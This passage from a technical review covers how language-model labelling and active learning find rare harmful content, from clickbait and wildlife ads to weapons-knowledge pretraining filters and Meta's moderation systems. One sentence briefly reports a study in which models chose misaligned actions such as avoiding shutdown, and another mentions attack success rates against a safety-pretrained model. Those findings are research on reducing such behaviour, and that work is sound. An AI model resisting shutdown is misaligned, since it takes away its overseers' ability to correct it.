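3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the software looks for pairs of ads that lie close together but have opposite labels.
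4. Experts label these pairs. If they don't have time for all of them, they start with pairs that cover more of the pool.
5. The team randomly splits the expert labels into two sets, one to fine-tune the model and one to test it. The retrained model starts the next round.

In the search for dangerous dares, such a pair might be "Ride on top of the bus" and "I rode on top of the bus". If the model gives them opposite labels, an expert can check whether the labels reflect the difference between the sentences or arose by chance. The rounds stop when the model's labels agree with the experts' labels as well as the experts agree with each other, or when the model stops improving.

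Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is important for rare categories. If two people each call 5% of ads clickbait at random, they will agree on 90.5% of ads, but their expected kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

The experiment used two tasks and two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model. One version of each model learned from about 100,000 crowdworker labels, and the other from the expert labels that the search had produced. The expert training set had 400 to 450 examples for the easier task and about 250 for the harder one.

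| Agreement with experts (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55–65% with a few hundred labels instead of 100,000. The smaller model performed about as well as before, but with far fewer labels. Even the best model agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowdworkers did.

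The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from selecting the ads, because the source of the labels also changed. Crowdworkers often disagreed with the experts, so 100,000 of their labels contained many errors. Having experts label a few hundred random ads, and crowdworkers label the selected pairs, would separate the two effects. Krause and Chang report that their method reliably beats crowd labels only when the experts' kappa is above about 0.8.

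The share of positives also rose, from about 5% of the crowd labels (roughly 5,000 ads) to about 40% of the expert labels (100 to 180 ads). The number of positive labels therefore fell by a factor of about 30 to 50, while the total number of labels fell by a factor of 200 to 400.

The test examples came from the same borderline pairs as the expert training examples. This probably favoured the models trained on those pairs, and performance on ordinary ads is unknown. The test also doesn't measure recall in the pool. If the first model labels a whole cluster of scams as benign, and no similar ad gets the opposite label, the cluster produces no pairs for experts to check.

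### A small sample labelled by GPT-4

A team can also have a language model label only part of the pool. Barbosa, Gondhali and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* with a system called LTS ("Learn to Sample"). It looks for adverts for animal products, many of which may come from protected species. A search for "shark" on eBay also returns toys, shirts and vacuum cleaners, and as few as 5% of the adverts in such a collection may be relevant.

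LTS first sorts all the ads into clusters by topic. It then has to divide its labels between clusters that have been useful so far and clusters it has barely tried, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. LTS uses a rule called Thompson sampling, which counts wins and losses for each cluster, draws a random number for each based on those counts, and picks the cluster with the highest number. A cluster with many wins tends to get high numbers, while the numbers for a cluster with few trials vary widely, so it can still be picked.

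LTS takes a batch of ads from the chosen cluster, favouring those that its current classifier predicts are relevant. GPT-4 labels the batch using a few-shot prompt with a description of the task, example ads and a short reason for each label. LTS then fine-tunes a BERT classifier with 110 million parameters on the new labels. If the classifier's F1 on expert-labelled ads improves, LTS keeps the new version and records a win for the cluster. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version and records a loss. Wins and losses count for less over time.

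Barbosa and colleagues tested LTS on three collections: 14,533 ads for shark, ray and chimaera products, 152,495 for leather goods and 699,907 for animal products in general. The table compares LTS with classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels for other samples, and with GPT-4 itself. Core-Set is an active-learning strategy that picks items far from those already labelled.

| F1 of text classifier | Shark products | Leather goods | Animal products |
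|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 77.4% | 46.5% | 74.5% |
| Keyword sample | 78.0% | 77.6% | 68.5% |
| Core-Set | 92.4% | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| LTS | 87.3% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 94.6% | 85.0% | 82.7% |

LTS beat random and keyword samples on all three tasks. Core-Set did better on the small shark collection. On animal products, however, it had labelled only 3,000 of the planned 4,000 ads after about three days, while LTS finished in under five hours. A version of LTS that also used pictures reached 94% on leather goods, but adding pictures lowered the score on animal products to 76.5%.

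The small classifier was about as accurate as GPT-4 on two tasks and worse on the third, so LTS's main advantage is cost. Labelling 2,000 ads cost about $40. Having GPT-4 classify the whole collection would have cost about $320 for shark products, $3,350 for leather goods and $14,000 for animal products. Using cheaper labellers lowered F1 to between 59% and 69% with GPT-4o mini, and to between 40% and 62% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

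Some of the scores are probably too high. Barbosa and colleagues describe a single set of about 500 expert-labelled ads for each task. If they used the same ads to choose which version of the classifier to keep and to calculate the final scores, those scores are inflated. The leather scores are also hard to compare, because recall equals accuracy for three of the four sampling methods. That happens when recall is averaged over relevant and irrelevant ads, rather than measuring how well the classifier finds relevant ones.

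On animal products, the classifier found 79% of the relevant ads and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. About a fifth of the test ads were relevant, and precision was 84%. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 53% if 5% of ads were relevant, and to less than 1% if 0.04% were.

### A prompt applied to every item

Language models have become cheap enough that a team may no longer need to sample a pool before searching it. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, searched 277,902 German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts for hostility towards immigrants. They prompted Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model, with a broad yes-or-no question about whether each comment discussed immigration or migrants. This cost $6.14, or about $22 per million comments.

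Llama kept 25,974 comments. GPT-5.2 then answered two narrower questions about each: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. This cost another $28. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 of these comments (21.8%) as hostile. If Llama missed very few hostile comments, they made up about 2% of the original pool, so filtering with the broad question raised their share about 11-fold.

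At GPT-5.2's price of about a tenth of a cent per comment, labelling all 699,907 animal ads would cost roughly $750 rather than $14,000, if ads cost no more to process than short comments. A cheaper model was also good enough here because the question was broad. The same version of Llama was one of the models that labelled poorly in the wildlife experiment, where it had to separate genuine animal products from imitations and fossils.

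Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check a sample of 500 comments that Llama had excluded, spread across the parties. GPT-5.2 found none about immigration. If those 500 were a simple random sample, then by the 3/n rule fewer than 0.6% of the 251,928 excluded comments, or about 1,500, would be about immigration. Recall would then be at least 79%. This bound depends on GPT-5.2's labels being right, and two language models may overlook the same coded language. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that people should check a sample too.

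They then tested whether active learning was still useful within the 25,974 comments. Starting from 30 labels, they added 50 in each of ten rounds, using four selection strategies. None reliably beat random sampling, whether people or language models supplied the labels. A likely reason is that the prompt had already done most of the filtering that active learning is usually used for. About a fifth of the remaining comments were hostile, so 500 random labels would include about 100 positives.

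Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for nearly the whole filtered pool also did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. When the prompt asked a single question instead of the two narrower ones, GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the comments hostile, and the advantage over human labels disappeared.

A prompt can also supply the seed set for a trained classifier, but the classifier may then miss positives that the prompt found. In *LAUD*, Chou and Chou (2025) searched 100,000 product names, most of them in Chinese, for coffee and tea. A small language model with a zero-shot prompt picked the first 16 names for a person to label. In each of nine more rounds, the person labelled the 16 names the model was least certain about, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on all the labels so far.

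After 160 labels, precision had risen from 18% to 98% for coffee and from 20.5% to 95% for tea, but the number of names flagged as coffee had fallen from 60,649 to 4,249. At those precisions, the prompt found about 10,900 coffee products and the trained model found about 4,200, so the trained model's recall was at most about 38%. These figures are approximate because Chou and Chou estimated precision from samples of 200 flagged names. But even if the prompt's precision was only 13%, the trained model found only about half as many coffee products as the prompt. Chou and Chou did not measure recall, and their headline result makes the trained model look better in every way.

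### How to choose the next items to label

*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys how language models can choose items, write new ones or supply labels in active learning. Most strategies for choosing items predate language models, and the best one depends on whether the team wants to find positives or train a better classifier.

On a yes-or-no question, least-confidence selection picks the items with scores nearest 0.5, while a search for positives picks the highest scores.

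In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) compared labelling the images a classifier scored highest with labelling those it was most uncertain about. They searched about 640,000 images for each of 450 kinds of object, with base rates of 0.11–0.20%. Each search began with five positives and 95 negatives and stopped at 2,000 labels. Labelling the highest-scoring images found 74% of the positives, compared with 57% for the most uncertain images. The resulting classifiers were almost equally good, with average precision of 0.693 and 0.695.

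SEALS was designed mainly to avoid scoring the whole pool in every round. It scores only the nearest neighbours of items people have already labelled. On a collection of 10 billion images, SEALS scored about 0.1% of the pool and chose new images to label in seconds on one machine. Scoring everything took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores. The two approaches produced about equally good classifiers.

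Searching near known examples works best when the positives resemble one another. In a second image collection, where some concepts made up as little as 0.002% of the pool, Coleman and colleagues got better results for "monster truck" and "blackberry" than for scattered concepts such as "meal" and "electric blue". Finding violations of a rule against dangerous dares might be more like finding "meal", because dares about roofs, trains and household chemicals share little vocabulary.

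*AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) introduced a way to search text pools more widely. In each round, the method chooses up to ten varied labelled examples from each class as "anchors". It then retrieves the 50 unlabelled texts most similar to each anchor and runs an ordinary selection strategy on the results. Changing the anchors every round moves the search to different parts of the pool.

The AnchorAL experiments used fine-tuned models at base rates from 0.09% to 1%. In a search for agricultural products at 0.09%, AnchorAL took about four minutes in total to choose items with a BERT classifier, compared with 85 minutes for SEALS. Scoring the whole pool in each round reached the six-hour limit after only 475 labels. AnchorAL found more positives than the alternatives at every stage, averaged over tasks and strategies.

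*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a large model and a small classifier together to choose which items people should label. The method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and selects items on which the combined prediction is uncertain. This helped greatly on some sets of photographs, where the large model was already accurate. On text, where the large model was often poor, the method usually did about as well as the best ordinary strategies or worse. None of the tests involved harmful content.

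### Groups missing from the seed set

Any search that starts from known positives risks finding only positives that resemble them. Suppose all the first examples of dangerous dares involve roofs. The classifier may score a dare about trains very low, so nobody labels it, and the next version of the classifier is trained without an example that would raise the score of such dares. Lesci and Vlachos call this "path dependence", and earlier researchers named the result the "missed cluster effect".

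A seed set built by keyword search contains only positives that use those keywords, so it doesn't solve the problem. In the wildlife experiment, the classifier trained on a keyword sample of shark ads had 94% precision but only 67% recall. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of "birth control", a seemingly precise search term for news about contraception. Articles that use it lean heavily towards Catholic views.

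Public datasets can introduce a similar bias. Markov and colleagues found that their model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful examples came from collections of short tweets.

Silcock and Löwe measured how well active learning recovers from a biased start. They used a public collection of social media comments in which about 1.3% were hate speech against a religious group. The seed set had 50 positives, all hateful comments about Muslims, and 50 random negatives. The pool also contained hate against Jews, Christians, Hindus and others, which the seed set lacked. Over ten rounds, each strategy chose 1,000 more comments for labelling, and they retrained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, after each round. They repeated the experiment 25 times.

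The most successful strategy was discriminative active learning. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments least similar to the labelled set. It doesn't use the main classifier's estimate of whether a comment is hateful, so it can pick comments that the main classifier classifies as harmless with high confidence.

The table shows final recall on new comments. The last column comes from a second test on news articles, where the seed covered world news and the search also had to find articles about sport.

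| Strategy | Hate against omitted groups | Hate against Muslims | Omitted news topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 56% |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% | 91% |

On news articles, almost any strategy corrected the bias, probably because sports articles are easy to recognise once a few have labels. On hate speech, discriminative active learning was the only one of these four strategies that found the omitted groups as reliably as the original group. Core-Set also picks unfamiliar comments but did no better than random sampling, so picking unfamiliar comments wasn't enough by itself. Silcock and Löwe could not explain the difference.

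The biased seed only partly explains the 2% for least confidence. Even when the seed included all the religious groups, the least-confidence classifier found only 5% of the hate speech. The number of positives each strategy sent for labelling is a more direct measure of the search itself. Least confidence picked 69, of which about 27 targeted omitted groups. Random sampling would be expected to pick about 12, including eight that targeted those groups. A team that only wanted more positives would therefore have done better with least confidence than with random sampling, even though least confidence produced a much worse classifier.

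Discriminative active learning picked 101 positives, 94 of them from the omitted groups. The pool contained 240 positives from those groups, so the method found about 39% of them with 1,000 labels, compared with 11% for least confidence. But it also uses many labels on unfamiliar but harmless text. On news articles, it picked only 83 positives, compared with 219 for least confidence, and its classifier had a lower F1.

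No strategy produced a good classifier for hate speech. Precision stayed below 0.2 for all of them, so more than four in five flagged comments were false positives. F1 also poorly reflected how much of the hate against omitted groups was found. A variant of discriminative active learning that balanced its choices between predicted positives and negatives had the highest F1 (0.18 compared with 0.16) but found only 37% of that hate.

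The experiment exaggerates the usual bias, because a real seed set would rarely contain only one group. The test set included only 63 hateful comments about the omitted groups, 26 of them about Jews and one about Mormons, so the combined recall is more reliable than the recall for any single religion.

### Whether prompted filters have the same blind spots

Silcock and Löwe did not test a prompted model, so applying their result to few-shot filters is an inference. Demonstrations resemble a seed set, and a model shown only hate against Muslims as positive demonstrations might give lower scores to hate against Hindus. But the prompt also contains a definition that can name every religion, and a large language model's training data covers all of them. Both are reasons to expect less bias than in a small classifier that learns the category from 50 examples.

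The risk is greater when the prompt only starts the search. A classifier trained on the prompt's selections can miss what the prompt missed and make further mistakes of its own, as the coffee results suggest. Google's method could keep missing an entire kind of clickbait if the first model labels it as benign. LTS visits different clusters, which should help, but it counts a cluster as a win only if the score on the expert-labelled ads improves. If those ads include no carved bone, for example, learning to recognise carved bone won't improve the score.

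The TikTok experiment partly checks a prompted filter on a large pool. Its sample of 500 excluded comments makes a very large gap in the filter's coverage unlikely, but could easily have missed a small one. If Llama had discarded 250 hostile comments that all used the same coded term, a random sample of 500 would have contained none of them about 60% of the time.

A more direct test would reuse Silcock and Löwe's data, which already has labels for each religious group. A researcher could use the same definition in three prompts, one with demonstrations about Muslims only, one with demonstrations about several religions and one with no demonstrations. Comparing recall on the groups left out of the demonstrations, at the same false-positive rate, would show whether the demonstrations make the model miss content about those groups. Repeating the comparison with a definition that doesn't list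 the religions would show how much the original definition helps to prevent this.

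## Experiments that filter training corpora

Researchers can judge a filter for training data by what a language model learns from the remaining text. In Anthropic's experiment of this kind, a prompted classifier scored highest on synthetic test documents, but adding it to a filter for real training data made the results slightly worse. Prompted models have worked better for labeling the data used to train small classifiers. Filtering with these classifiers can remove much of a model's knowledge of a subject, using less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

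### What a trained model reveals about a filter

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. To test a filter, researchers pretrain one model on unfiltered text and another on filtered text, then give both the same tests. If the filter missed most of the harmful documents, the model trained on filtered text will still correctly answer many questions about their contents. If the filter removed documents about ordinary chemistry, that model will do badly on ordinary chemistry questions. Labelling a sample of the unflagged documents would rarely reveal what the filter missed, because so few of them are harmful.

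The test takes a lot of computation. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) required about 15,600 hours of graphics processor time. The test is also indirect, because a model can pass an exam without knowing the subject. Several of these experiments use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge that is harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three language models had answered correctly from the choices alone.

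### Anthropic's pretraining filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built six kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | How it judges a document | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | learns from documents labelled harmful or harmless | a language model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
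| Prompted | applies written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned | compares an ordinary model with one trained on harmful documents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Perplexity, prompted | compares an ordinary model with one that has harmful documents in its prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | learns from single words and pairs of neighbouring words | a tiny word-based model |
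| Named entities | measures how densely a document mentions listed names | none |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A language model assigns a higher probability to a dangerous dare when its prompt already contains several others, so its perplexity on that dare falls. The perplexity classifiers flag a document when the model exposed to harmful text predicts it much better than the ordinary model does. The prompted version uses demonstrations but no question. By contrast, Chen and colleagues describe the classifier with the constitution as a zero-shot prompt.

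The team had no labelled documents for testing, so it generated some. The harmless ones were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the same model without the usual training to refuse. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. If half the documents were harmful and both kinds of error were equally common, these scores would mean four and six mistakes per 100 documents, respectively.

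Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small classifier scanned it instead. Adding the list of named entities to the small classifier brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step gave worse results than the small classifier alone, and scores on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling.

Chen and colleagues therefore chose the small classifier alone. To keep the comparison fair, they drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool, so both models trained on the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. They measure the effect on the part of the score above chance:

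share of above-chance score kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 67%

The filter cut the above-chance score by a third without significantly lowering performance on prose, code, maths, general knowledge or ordinary science. The absolute change is small partly because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, which is the most that even a perfect filter could have removed.

### Why the prompted classifier may have failed

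Chen and colleagues suggest that they misjudged the prompted classifier because of distribution shift between their test documents and a real corpus. The test documents were direct answers to exam questions, whereas a real corpus also contains research papers, news reports, histories and safety manuals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the test documents, which may have made them easier for a classifier based on the same model to label correctly. Anthropic found a similar gap between synthetic and real data with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Real conversations were often ambiguous in ways that the synthetic data captured poorly.

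The shift from synthetic to real documents alone does not fully explain the result, because the small classifier's F1 was also measured on the synthetic documents and that classifier worked on the real corpus. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the definition of harm is too subtle for a simple prompt, but that a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. This is plausible for weapons-related science because, according to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), dangerous and legitimate knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. A few-shot prompt with near misses might have done better, but Chen and colleagues did not report trying one.

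Recall may also depend on how the steps are combined. If Claude reviewed only documents that the small classifier had flagged, it could return documents to the corpus but never remove additional ones. For example, if the small classifier caught 90% of the harmful documents and Claude agreed on 90% of those, the combined recall would be 81%. Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, which could offset part of this loss, but lowering the small classifier's threshold would not recover harmful documents that Claude returns to the corpus.

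Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored pretraining data with both a small trained classifier and a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They kept the higher score for each document, so either model could flag a document that the other had missed. Attacks on their finished model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. However, the researchers had also rewritten harmful text and added examples of refusals, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from filtering.

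WMDP scores could also have made a correct prompt look worse than it was. The benchmark tests background knowledge, much of which a model can learn from ordinary research papers. A prompted classifier that looked for weapons information might rightly leave those papers in the corpus, and a model trained on them would still answer the questions. In that case, the small classifier would have lowered the WMDP score further because it removed more of the surrounding science.

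None of this explains a score higher than the unfiltered model's. That difference may be noise. If the 0.4-point margins are standard errors, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.6 points, or 7% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. Experts could help settle this by labelling a few hundred real documents on which the two classifiers disagree. For now, the experiment is stronger evidence against using synthetic documents to choose a filter than against prompted filters in general.

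### The cost of prompting over a whole corpus

The cost depends on the relative sizes of the filter and the model in training. Reading one token with a model of P parameters takes about 2P arithmetic operations, while training that model on the token takes about 6P. If the filter reads every token once, then roughly:

filtering cost / training cost = filter's parameters / (3 × trained model's parameters)

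Filtering a training corpus with a model as large as the one being trained adds about a third to the computation needed for training. Deep Ignorance used 550 billion training tokens. One pass over them with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 would have taken about 2.5 times the computation that O'Brien and colleagues report for training, not counting the computation needed to process the prompt.

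In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), a small classifier took about 579 GPU-hours to score a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens took 6,300 GPU-hours. A prompted Qwen model needed about 13,000 GPU-hours to write short comments on only a tenth of the documents in that training set. A yes-or-no verdict would take less time than a comment, but even a much faster prompted model would have added heavily to the total GPU-hours.

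By the same formula, a 7-billion-parameter filter would add only about 0.3% to the compute needed to train a 700-billion-parameter model. Large prompted models can also cover collections much smaller than a pretraining corpus. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later ran a prompted Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

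### How other filters obtained their labels

Most corpus filters reduce cost by running a large model on only a sample of the text, much as LTS did with wildlife adverts. *Deep Ignorance* and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) show two ways to do this.

| | Deep Ignorance | Token-level filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted knowledge | biology related to biological threats | medicine, as a harmless stand-in |
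| Source of labels | expert-selected papers, plus Llama's labels for web pages | features inside a language model that Claude judged to be medical |
| What scanned the corpus | a keyword list, with or without a small classifier | a small classifier |
| What it removed | whole documents | individual tokens |
| Largest model trained | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |

O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 papers that experts had linked to the unwanted knowledge. They prompted Llama 3.3 to extract technical terms from the papers in the training split and check each term for relevance, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. The keyword filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. In the two-step version, ModernBERT, a small language model, reviewed the flagged documents and returned some to the corpus.

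ModernBERT's training data consisted mainly of scientific papers, which are unlike most web pages. To reduce this mismatch, O'Brien and colleagues had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also prompted Llama 3.3 to label about 75,000 web documents. All the filtering work, including these preparations, used 0.83% as much computation as training. Llama accounted for about two-thirds of that, although it labelled only a tiny fraction of the corpus.

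The keyword list had a recall of 98% on labelled test documents. Its precision was 58% on documents from the expert collections and 44% once the test included web pages. The recall figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the web pages that Llama labelled had all failed the keyword test already. They can't reveal harmful pages that the list missed. The trained models provide better evidence:

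| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Choices hidden | General exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords, then ModernBERT | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords, then ModernBERT | Keywords, then ModernBERT | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when the researchers hid the choices and compared the probability each model assigned to each answer. The keyword filter removed 8.4% of the documents in main training and 9.4% in the final stage. Adding ModernBERT in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 5.0%, with little effect on the exam results.

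A review step therefore doesn't have to make a filter less effective. ModernBERT used a strict threshold, returning a document only if every part of the text scored about 1% or lower. Anthropic's prompted reviewer may have been more lenient.

Further training on 300 million tokens about the unwanted subject also failed to teach it to the filtered models. They could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it finds by searching the web.

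A keyword list can be enough when the loss of harmless text is acceptable. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used one in *Alignment Pretraining* to remove discussion of AI, which made up 9.3% of their pretraining data. The share of test questions on which the model chose a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, fell from 45% to 31%. Adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI to unfiltered data lowered the share to 9%.

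### Labels for single tokens

Deleting an otherwise harmless document because of a few unwanted sentences wastes the rest of its text. Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and a prompted Claude Sonnet 4 classified each description as medical or not. Discarding unreliable descriptions left 600 medical features.

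The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover a whole phrase. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and used it to scan the corpus. Claude was prompted to classify descriptions of features, so it did not have to read the corpus.

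For comparison, they built a document filter from labels that Claude Sonnet 4 gave to whole documents. Its F1 on test documents was 0.941, while the token classifier's F1 on test tokens was 0.894. These scores measure different tasks and did not predict which filter would work better. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but lost only a little performance in biology.

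Rathi and Radford had Claude label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of the sentence or document it was in. Token classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse filters than those trained on the detailed labels. A team could therefore prompt a model to label sentences instead of using the sparse autoencoder.

### Errors that pass to the smaller classifier

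A small classifier can sometimes correct mistakes in its training labels. Rathi and Radford trained classifiers on labels from a deliberately weak model. The token classifiers became more accurate than that model, but the document classifiers were consistently less accurate than it. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the token classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, but this also removed more harmless text.

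A harm classifier can flag many benign documents when applied to a new corpus. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score web pages for harm from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier on about 10,000 of these labels. Minder and colleagues applied a released version to a different collection, where it gave about 1% of documents the highest score. Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 of these documents, confirmed only 2.7% as severe, and classified 61% as benign, including spam, source code and safety data sheets.

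Such low precision is expected for a rare category. Claude's labels could also be wrong. The audit covered only documents that scored 3 or more, so it didn't measure how much harmful content the classifier missed. Minder and colleagues could tolerate the false positives because they added comments to flagged documents instead of deleting them.

A small classifier can also learn shortcuts from good labels. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines classifiers trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. Rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style could raise its score enough to get it into the training data.

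These experiments support using prompted models to label a sample, provided someone checks the small classifier on the corpus it will filter. They don't show how many labels are enough, since Deep Ignorance used about 198,000 training documents and the token classifier drew on 128,000. None of them compared matching models trained on text filtered with prompted labels and with expert labels, which would show how much accuracy filters lose by using prompted labels.

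The results may also depend on the kind of harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering provides durable protection when it removes whole fields of science, but not when the target is toxicity or a narrower scientific topic. A filter can remove most sources of the many facts a model needs to learn virology, but a model can learn to write a threat from ordinary sentences that no filter would remove.

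## What deployed systems report

Companies that run prompted models on live traffic report that the models handle millions of items, cost far less than human review and can apply a new rule within days or weeks. They rarely publish error rates, and several of their systems depend on many more labeled examples than the prompt contains. In an outside test on Bluesky, a social network, the best prompted model found about five times as many harmful posts as the platform's own moderation. Another model flagged a third of all posts despite good published benchmark scores.

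### What companies publish

Unlike benchmarks, company reports can show whether a filter keeps working on live traffic, what it costs to run and what changes on the platform after launch. The company has the traffic, the bills and the records from before the launch.

Reports on deployed systems usually leave out absolute error rates and any estimate of how much harmful content the system missed. Most of their results are relative, so "twice as many violations found" could mean that recall rose from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. Outsiders can rarely check the figures, and companies have little reason to announce a system that failed.

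*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms looking for new images of child sexual abuse have relied on very few classifiers, whose makers published little about how well they work. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released one with a model card that covers tests on stored data, tests on live traffic, precision and performance across demographic groups. The classifier is a trained image model, but companies could publish the same information about a prompted filter.

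### Meta's Few-Shot Learner

Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) introduced Few-Shot Learner, a system for enforcing new rules on Facebook and Instagram. Meta explained that collecting and labelling enough examples for an ordinary classifier took several months, while Few-Shot Learner could act on a new kind of content within weeks. It processed text and images in more than 100 languages and had three modes:

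| Mode | What the team supplies |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | a description of the policy |
| Few-shot | a description and fewer than 50 demonstrations |
| Low-shot | a small number of examples for fine-tuning the model |

The system classified text by judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers call entailment. For the dangerous dares, it would pair a comment such as "Everyone should try the roof jump" with the sentence "This encourages a dangerous stunt." The model then judged whether the comment supported the added sentence, so adding a category only required writing a new sentence to pair with the comments.

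The limit of 50 examples doesn't include the labels already used to train the model. Meta first trained Few-Shot Learner on billions of general language examples, then on violating and borderline posts it had labelled over the years, and finally on short texts that explained policies. The system therefore shows how few labels a company needs for a new rule when it already has years of labels for earlier ones. Google's experiment with PaLM, which learned a new rule from five examples, had a similar advantage.

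Meta described two uses. One was to find posts that discouraged COVID-19 vaccination with misleading or sensational claims, such as "Vaccine or DNA changer?" The other was to improve an existing classifier for posts that come close to inciting violence, such as "Does that guy need all of his teeth?" Both examples rely on hints that few older labelled posts would have contained.

Meta measured the effect with A/B tests, which normally compare users who have a new system with similar users who don't. It reported that Few-Shot Learner helped reduce the prevalence of these kinds of content but did not publish the size of the reduction. However, it described the tests as comparing prevalence before and after the launch. If they had no simultaneous control group, other changes during that time could have affected the result.

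Meta reported that Few-Shot Learner outperformed other few-shot methods on benchmarks by 12% on average and by up to 55%. That comparison doesn't show how much the system added to Facebook's existing classifiers. A second Meta announcement, *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content*, included a chart of falling hate speech. But it credited the fall to Few-Shot Learner together with existing classifiers, other technical improvements and changes to the News Feed, so the chart can't show how much Few-Shot Learner contributed.

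### Meta's newer systems

In March, Meta (2026) announced "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement, without mentioning Few-Shot Learner. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. According to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), Meta first used Google's Gemini and then switched to its own model, trained on the decisions of human moderators. If so, Meta now uses very many labels instead of a few.

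Language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests by June, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta planned to hand over more than 90% of the review work for some formats to AI by the end of the year.

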